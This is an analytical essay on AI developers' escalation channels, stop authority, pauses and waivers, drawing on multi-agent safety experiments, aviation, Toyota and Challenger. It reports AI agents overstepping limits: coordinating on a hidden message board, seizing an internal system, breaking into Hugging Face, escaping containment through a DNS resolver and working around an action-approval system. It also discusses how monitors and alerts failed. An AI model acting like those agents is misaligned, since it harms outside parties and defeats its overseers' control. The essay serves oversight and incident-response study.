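The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, which was over budget. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would catch at most half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams often chose differently from single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two.

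Part of this pattern reversed on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from one reassuring test.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. The table shows each arrangement's percentage-point gain over the ordinary team in the share of cases caught, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain remained after a statistical adjustment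 for those behaviors.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the role worked by getting someone to test the program and fix it. The manager wrote the specification and gave it to every coder. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own part. Using the safety lead and the specification together was the most reliable arrangement on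 both jobs, although with one model it closed only part of the gap on the news task.

The safety lead's effect is more certain than its causal explanation. The model that read the transcripts had information about how each run ended, which could have biased its judgment despite instructions to rely on quotations. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were Anthropic's, and the jobs forced a conflict between safety and business goals that may not arise in ordinary engineering.

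Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. That last instruction is roughly what a company gives its staff when it announces that safety is everyone's job.

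## Escalation channels and the power to stop work

An engineer who recognizes a breach of policy usually can't fix it alone and needs an escalation channel, a defined route for taking a concern to someone who can act on it. That person needs stop authority, the recognized power to halt a training run, evaluation or release.

A concern must pass through five stages to stop work. Someone notices a problem and reports it, and someone else triages it by judging how urgent it is. A person with authority then decides whether to stop the work, and engineers stop it. Later, somebody decides when it can restart. If each of the five stages works 80% of the time, only about a third of the problems that should stop work will do so (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

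Companies tend to advertise the reporting stage. When current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024 about the right to warn the public of AI risks, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline helps people who are afraid to speak, so it would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, and nothing in the public record suggests they were afraid to mention them.

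### What OpenAI's staff saw before July 19

The fullest account of those weeks is in OpenAI's technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary the company published the same day in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
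| June 27 | After an alert, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to a cyberattack evaluation and the message board | Advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
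| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to the breach at Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running at all |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI realized that its own models were probably the attackers.

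OpenAI hasn't explained whether the team that saw the first signs in May told anyone else, so outsiders can't tell whether reporting or triage failed. The leaders responsible for the response on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating, even though the team had come across the board in May and on-call staff had come across it in June.

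To the July responders, who lacked that knowledge, this looked like an ordinary security problem. They closed the weakness they had found, and rebuilding the system happened to wipe the message board. But nobody had dealt with the agents' tendency to work together to break the rules. On July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

Aviation had a similar failure in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake there, and all 92 people on board died. In both cases someone had the information early enough but had no routine way to get it to the next people in danger.

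On June 27 the warning reached people whose job was to respond. In their defense, the evaluation was supposed to make models hack, so signs of hacking nearby could easily look normal. The alert also stands out more in hindsight than it did among all the harmless ones the same staff had to clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* judged that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, though the summary says "should have".

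It would have been better for the on-call staff to ask whether the chance of harm was large enough to justify a short pause, but they may have asked whether the activity was probably harmful. If pausing the evaluation for a day would cost $50,000 in idle computers and lost time, and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million, a pause is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the break-in. Someone who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should therefore still pause, provided they would use the pause to investigate.

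OpenAI also doesn't say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on their own authority, only that they "advised" that stopping wasn't required. If they could only advise, then either somebody else accepted the advice or nobody made a decision.

### Why the stop took ten days

OpenAI decided quickly to stop after July 19 but was slow to carry out the decision. It stopped the active runs of the evaluation shortly after investigating the alert, and blocked new ones on July 20. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

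A person with full authority to stop a model can stop only the copies they know about. Research teams copy checkpoints, train new models from them and leave small jobs running, so a stop order depends on an up-to-date list of what is running and where. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. Its later Control Room system removes most of the delay in finding and stopping the work it covers.

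In early July, restarting got much less attention than stopping. The evaluations were running again two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and OpenAI hasn't published who approved the restart or what evidence they required. After July 20 the company became stricter, allowing models back one workload at a time, subject to monitoring, review and limits on network access. It didn't automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber evaluations. Longer pauses in training followed.

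A company should let many people stop a run, because a needless stop does little harm compared with a missed one. It should let fewer people restart the run, and the team waiting for the results shouldn't be among them, because that team has a strong incentive to accept the first plausible repair.

### The thirty-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rules, monitors alert both security and research staff, and the company aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

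In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless someone shows that the alert was false. The responder no longer has to justify an expensive interruption to colleagues before knowing what is happening. A busy responder who does nothing has broken the rule.

In the worst case, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That would have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But an hour may be too long for a faster model or one that has already reached the internet. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

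The phrase "false positive" leaves a loophole. On June 27, staff confirmed that the alert had flagged real activity, traced the activity to an evaluation and let it continue. Read strictly, the new rule would have required a pause, because the alert was correct. But an engineer could still call such an alert a false positive because the activity was "only an evaluation", which is roughly the judgment that failed in June. OpenAI could close the loophole by requiring responders to show that the activity was permitted as well as explain it.

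The September alert about a training agent that was questioning an outside chatbot was an early test of the new arrangements. The job ran for two and a half hours after someone began reviewing the alert, five times the limit. If the alert counted as severe, OpenAI broke its own rule within weeks of publishing it. Otherwise, the severe category was too narrow, because it excluded a case in which a model in training had got around its isolation.

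OpenAI also promised to add a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It had found that this behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which helps explain why the responders in July treated it as a break-in. The protocol will list behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will cover concerns from employees as well as from monitors. With such a list, the team in May wouldn't have needed to decide whether a few odd messages were worth escalating.

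The last part of the plan covers who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on these powers but didn't publicly name the roles that would hold them. Staff need this detail more than the public does, because an engineer working at three in the morning has to know whether they may stop the run themselves and, if not, whom to call.

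### The cord on the assembly line

Car factories have decades of experience with letting any worker trigger a stop. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord. A light and a tune alert the team leader while the line keeps moving. If the leader can deal with the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, usually in less than a minute, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

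Most pulls therefore don't stop the line. A worker only has to think that something may be wrong, and help arrives before anyone has to decide whether to stop. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule is similar, since work stops unless someone clears the alert in time. But at Toyota, any worker on the line can start the clock. The clock OpenAI has described starts when a monitor raises a severe alert, and OpenAI hasn't said whether an engineer's report would also start it.

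The best-known evidence comes from a plant in Fremont, California. General Motors had closed it after years of poor quality, strikes and absenteeism. In 1984 it reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture managed by Toyota, which used the cord and the rest of Toyota's system. About 85% of its first workers came from the old plant. According to Paul Adler's 1993 study *Time-and-Motion Regained*, NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant by the end of 1986, and absenteeism fell from 20–25% to 3–4%.

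Nobody can say how much of this came from the cord, because Toyota also changed the training, the way teams worked and the relationship with the union. It promised to avoid layoffs, and kept the promise when sales fell in the late 1980s. This probably made workers more willing to pull the cord, since people who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to hide a mistake. GM had little success with the same methods at its Van Nuys plant, where managers and workers distrusted each other. It closed that plant in 1992.

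An AI developer could make pausing work as easy and routine as pulling the cord. For example, any engineer could pause any evaluation for an hour by typing a one-line explanation, and someone more senior would have to approve a longer pause. Most pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, which is fine if they are short. Staff would get used to pausing, so nobody would have to use the power for the first time in an emergency.

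The bar for pausing a large training run should be higher. The run can restart from its last checkpoint, so a pause loses little work, but the computers sit idle in the meantime. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every hour of pause costs $200,000. A developer might let any engineer summon the person on duty at once, and let that person pause the run without asking anyone. This would be similar to Toyota's system, where pulling the cord first calls the team leader.

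### What pilots leave unsaid

People with the right to speak often stay silent in front of someone senior. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The captain was flying in about 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying roughly equally. One explanation is that first officers are slower to correct captains than captains are to correct them. Captains may also take the controls in difficult conditions, which would produce the same pattern.

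Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline about times when they felt they should have raised a safety concern. The crew had spoken up in only about half of those cases, even though aircrew share the consequences of an accident. First officers often worried about damaging their relationship with the captain, while cabin crew more often feared punishment or expected speaking up to make no difference. The crew chose the episodes themselves and relied on memory, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

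Airlines responded by training whole crews, beginning around 1980. Junior members practice stating a concern plainly and repeating it, and captains practice inviting challenges. Reviews of this training generally find that crews like it and behave better in simulators. Its effect on accidents is hard to measure because accidents are rare.

The cockpit evidence suggests that formal authority to stop work is less effective than it appears. An engineer who is allowed to pause a famous researcher's run may still only ask whether the logs look a bit odd. Some airlines and hospitals teach a short script that gets stronger at each step: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue". Everyone on the team has learned that the last phrase means they should stop and talk, so a junior person can follow the script instead of working out how to make an accusation politely.

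### Anthropic's channels for staff

Anthropic describes three main channels through which employees can raise safety concerns. An emergency alert system handles incidents of possible harmful use of the company's services. A general forum takes suggestions for improving safety and is suited to vague worries. An anonymous channel takes reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, and these reports lead to an investigation.

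An engineer who sees the kind of warning sign that OpenAI's team saw in May may not know where to report it. An agent that misbehaves in an internal test may not break the policy, is not a customer misusing the service, and needs a faster response than a suggestion. Anthropic has separate procedures for safety incidents in a framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. But if staff don't know which channel to use, a company with several can have the same problem as OpenAI, with each group holding only part of the information.

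Anthropic published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how it worked at the time. Staff could report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside supplier of reporting systems, and the policy also seemed to cover some research partners and testing organizations. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. AIWI welcomed the publication and Anthropic's promise to monitor how the system performs. It also noted that the policy left out other kinds of misconduct, and that four of the six major AI companies had published no such policy.

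The reporting process was weak on independence. An employee who thought a release broke the policy had to report it to the officer, who had probably approved the release. The alternative recipient, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, was also an insider. She and Kaplan were both among the company's founders, and she is the chief executive's sister.

Anthropic has since widened the choice of recipients. The third version of its policy first appeared in February 2026, and the recipients in its current text include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms, document all reports and protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including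 those the company couldn't substantiate.

Telling the board about unconfirmed reports too is a good rule, because otherwise whoever ran the investigation could keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. A director who sees ten reports and no confirmed breaches can at least ask how the company investigated the reports.

Some of the problem remains. The executive who doesn't report to the officer presumably still answers to the chief executive, and the policy has no similar route for a complaint about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only if it finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. Otherwise the directors may not hear of the report for up to three months, which is long enough for a model to reach the public. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to pause a release while someone investigates a report about it, so an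 employee's correct report may be confirmed too late to stop the release.

Anonymity also offers less protection when few people knew about the problem. If only three people saw a test result before someone altered it, a report detailed enough to investigate will narrow the possible reporters to three, even if the software hides the sender's name. Anthropic partly avoids this by sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance, because it is harder to guess who reported a problem when more people could have noticed it.

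### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which investigated the models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and added that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". It didn't publicly describe the violations. It also responded to the researchers in a staff memo (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over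 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Koch (2026) relays more of their explanations in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and said he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

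In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press and wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies.

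Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that holds dangerous research has to control where its information goes, and may have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff. The researchers know what OpenAI told them but perhaps not everything it found. Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a written rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have chosen to enforce it against people it had come to distrust.

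In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. The company's stated reason for the dismissal was a leak, which he described as a harmless document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

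### What fear does to a channel

The researchers' dispute with OpenAI is mainly about contact with outsiders, and none of them is known to have lost their job for using an internal hotline. The dismissals could still weaken the company's internal channels, because employees who can't see the evidence have to guess what the three did wrong. Those who guess cautiously will share less with everyone, including the outside evaluators OpenAI invited.

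Fear matters most when few people know about a problem. Suppose four employees see the same warning sign, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that nobody does rises to 66%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, but a dismissal frightens colleagues all at once, and each may also assume that someone braver will speak.

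AIWI cites two figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to show the risk of reporting internally. In 2021, 75% of people behind successful cases had gone to their employer first, and 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. Together, these figures would make retaliation about six times as likely for people who reported internally first. The comparison is rough because the figures describe different groups of people, and an employer can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has reported. But the figures show why a promise of protection may not reassure an employee, and why the National Whistleblower Center urges caution about internal channels.

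After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a reporting program for pilots in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names from the reports before anyone else sees them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid the FAA's penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports, though that number alone doesn't prove that flying became safer.

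An AI company could adopt the same bargain for honest mistakes with sensitive information. Employees who promptly reported an accidental disclosure, or a file they shouldn't have been able to open, could not be fired over it, and someone outside their management chain would hold the report. The company could still punish deliberate leaks. Such a rule would have protected Wang if her account is complete. If OpenAI knows of something more serious, it could still have acted under the rule, and colleagues would have had a clearer idea of what the dismissals were for.

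## Pauses, waivers and rewritten rules

Suppose an engineer tells the right person, the day before a release, that a required test ran on the wrong checkpoint. The company can pause the release until someone runs the test on the correct checkpoint. It can make an exception for this release, which is a waiver if someone records it. Or it can change the rule so that the old result counts.

A pause, a waiver or a rewritten rule can be reasonable, since tests break and some rules turn out to be mistakes. But a waiver or a rewritten rule can also let a company do what it wanted to do anyway, so it matters how the company chooses among the three. OpenAI paused work twice in the summer and fall of 2026, and those pauses show what can make a developer stop.

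### What OpenAI stopped

| What stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Late July | After two weeks |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | August 7 | As each job met the requirements |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | August 28 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Announced September 25 | Training resumed October 1 |

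The first three pauses did not affect most of the company's work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the company had not paused all research or all training, and had not paused any customer products. On September 1, four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, which probably cost more.

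### The framework or the breach?

OpenAI had two reasons to stop work in July and August, and named both in its announcement. Its model had broken into Hugging Face, and its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The same day, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems.

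The breach is the more likely cause of the two-week pause, which began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6. Earlier that week, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

It is easier to credit the framework with the pause of August 7. OpenAI said it paused because of the finding, and Forlini reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached Critical. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so it stopped earlier than a strict reading of the framework required. It might have read the framework less cautiously if one of its models hadn't just attacked another company, but outsiders can't know.

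The framework gave much less guidance about the breach itself. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, so they don't cover how staff should respond when a model believed to be weaker misbehaves. OpenAI had underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, and its leaders had to decide for themselves what to do. Under the same policy, different leaders might have fixed the hole and carried on.

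A developer could fix this by adding incidents to the conditions of its gates. For example, if a model gained access to an outside company's systems without permission, all training of related models would stop until a named person approved a restart. The pause would then no longer depend on how alarmed executives were at the time.

### The second pause

The second pause followed the incident in which a training agent questioned an outside chatbot. The agent escaped containment on September 20 through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses. The automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so someone had to stop the run by hand.

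The harm seems to have been slight, but OpenAI stopped much more than it had in July and August. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This escape was the first the company had disclosed since announcing new security measures in August. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concluded that those measures had been insufficient.

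OpenAI handled this restart better than the one in July, when it resumed cyber evaluations two days after agents took over an internal system. This time it announced beforehand that training would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one with better alignment.

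OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It had tested its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the restart three weeks later, when the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

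The weak part of the condition was "additional red-teaming", because it had no pass mark. Even if testers find five flaws and engineers fix them, a sixth may remain. A stricter rule would have required repeating the red-teaming until a round of a set size found no new flaws. OpenAI also set the condition and decided when it had been met.

The September pause involved no new capability threshold, so like the two-week pause, it followed an incident. A narrower pause also followed an incident. OpenAI stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model worked around the system that approved its actions. Of these four pauses, only the one on August 7 clearly began with a written threshold.

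The framework still gave OpenAI a reason to stop work on Astra before Astra had harmed anyone. But a company that stops mainly after incidents will act too late to prevent the first one.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had already found by then that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

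### Waivers before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA already had a gate that should have dealt with this fault.

The gate, called a launch constraint, barred the shuttle from flying until engineers had resolved a particular problem or a manager had lifted the constraint and given a reason. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, placed one on the O-rings in July 1985, after an inspection showed that hot gas had burned through a seal on a flight that April. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last flight.

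The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's senior managers apparently didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, although the agency's rules required Marshall to tell them about the constraint. The manager who imposed the constraint could also lift it without having to explain why to anyone more senior. Five days before the launch, staff marked the O-ring problem as closed in NASA's tracking system, which Mulloy later told the commission was a mistake.

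Each waiver covered a single flight, but renewing it had become part of preparing for a launch, so the expiry date did little to keep the exception from becoming permanent.

### How the damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. She also concluded that engineers and managers together had gradually changed what they counted as acceptable, which she called the normalization of deviance.

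The engineers who designed the joint expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When they found the first damage, after the second shuttle flight in 1981, they investigated, ran tests and concluded that a seal could lose more material than this one had and still work. There was also a second seal behind it. NASA kept flying, and similar damage on later flights was within the range that engineers had already accepted. When worse damage appeared, they analyzed that too and widened the range.

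No single step looks reckless, since somebody had data for each one. But the standard had moved from no damage to no more damage than had already been explained. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the seals weren't designed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

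The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Twenty-four missions had returned safely before Challenger's last launch. The same calculation used for a model that fails every trial of a dangerous task gives an upper limit of 12% on the chance of disaster per flight, at 95% confidence. For the six flights under the waiver alone, the upper limit is 39%.

The night before the launch is harder to fit into Vaughan's account. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, because the worst leak they had seen was on the coldest flight. The forecast was far colder, but NASA managers objected to the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Many readers see this as ordinary pressure from a customer. Vaughan answers that the engineers' data were incomplete, and that by then people expected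 them to prove a launch was unsafe. Both explanations are probably partly right. Years of waivers had shifted the burden of proof, and the pressure that night made it harder to shift it back.

NASA kept granting waivers. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators counted 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

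OpenAI's staff reasoned in a similar way on June 27, when they traced suspicious activity to a cyberattack evaluation and let it run. Having an explanation made the activity seem acceptable. In September, by contrast, when an agent had done little more than question a chatbot, OpenAI treated this as proof that its isolation didn't work, much as NASA might have responded to the first eroded seal.

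### Waivers that stay exceptional

A company could prevent some of this by deciding in advance what would end a waiver. Before the first waived flight, NASA's engineers could have written down how much erosion would ground the shuttle. They could still have raised the limit later, but only by changing a number they had set themselves. An AI developer that releases a model with an unexplained test result could record what it expects in the first month of use and what would make it withdraw the model.

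Each further waiver of the same rule should also be harder to get. A project lead might grant the first, the head of safety the second and the board the third, so the directors would learn of repeated waivers early. By the third, the company should either fix the problem or admit that it no longer believes in the rule.

AI developers publish very little about the exceptions they grant. The closest example is Anthropic's list of four shortfalls in its first year, but the company found these lapses afterwards, and nobody seems to have approved them in advance. A developer could publish the number of waivers it granted each quarter without revealing anything sensitive. A company that reported none for several years would deserve some suspicion.

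### An edit eight days before the rule applied

A company that changes a rule has no exception to record, because it complies with the new version. Anthropic has made two such changes that people often cite together, but they were quite different.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards it had never used before. ASL-3 is meant for models that might help people with fairly modest skills make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes a standard for protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic had narrowed that standard on May 14. The standard already did not cover theft by employees acting for a foreign state, and the new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those who have or can ask for lasting access to the systems that handle the weights.

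The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. The company disclosed the edit in the policy's public changelog, and the new scope is defensible because it is very hard to stop skilled employees from stealing something they handle every day. People who start implementing a security standard may also be the first to notice that it is too demanding.

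But if Anthropic already met the old standard, it had no urgent need for the change. If it didn't, the old policy would have forced it to delay the model or use it without the required protection. The new standard gives readers no sign of a possible shortfall. A recorded waiver would have been better, because Anthropic could have released the model while stating that its defenses against insiders fell short and setting a date to fix them.

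### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. It removed Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved protection against theft by the most capable governments to its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model able to do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, but the company no longer promises to do so.

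Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length. His most familiar argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, it loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models, and less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation that bound everyone, but he no longer thought sufficient regulation was likely.

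He also argued that some of the old requirements distorted safety work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to spend heavily or even to stop, so the people assessing the model had a reason to find that it had not. It is easy to interpret unclear evidence in the convenient direction without noticing, and Anthropic describes its evidence on biological risk as unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, the company has a stronger model.

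Third, Karnofsky argued that a single company can't meet some of the requirements. The research institute RAND, whose security levels Anthropic uses, judges that the highest level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from governments. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. That is probably true, and outsiders would have found this harder to detect than an openly weakened promise.

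### The case against the change

The critics mainly complained that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others said that people had taken jobs because of it. In their view, readers expected the company to change the details as it learned, but to keep its basic commitment to stop if the danger outgrew its safeguards. If a company can drop a commitment whenever its leaders no longer agree with it, then people could only ever rely on its leaders' current opinion.

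Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. The older versions of the policy partly support him, since GovAI notes that they contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was therefore always conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the promise was firm.

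Some critics accepted that competition was a real obstacle, but argued that a company forced by market pressure to give up protections it considers necessary should be telling the public so as loudly as it can. GovAI similarly thought that Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Others pointed out that the people making the decision stood to become very rich if the company did well.

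GovAI's view was negative at first but became more favorable. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. It preferred the third because it considered honesty about the limits better than a commitment nobody would follow. It valued the new Risk Reports and the public list of safety goals, but both still rely mostly on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

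I think GovAI dismissed the idea of an escape clause too quickly. It feared that such a clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own model added little risk. That is a real danger, but Anthropic could have written a strict clause that kept the duty to pause and required a public waiver, approved by the board, each time it went ahead without the safeguards. Under version 3, going ahead is the default. The Risk Reports are supposed to describe gaps between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends to the industry, so some record will remain, but the board has to give advance approval only in a special case.

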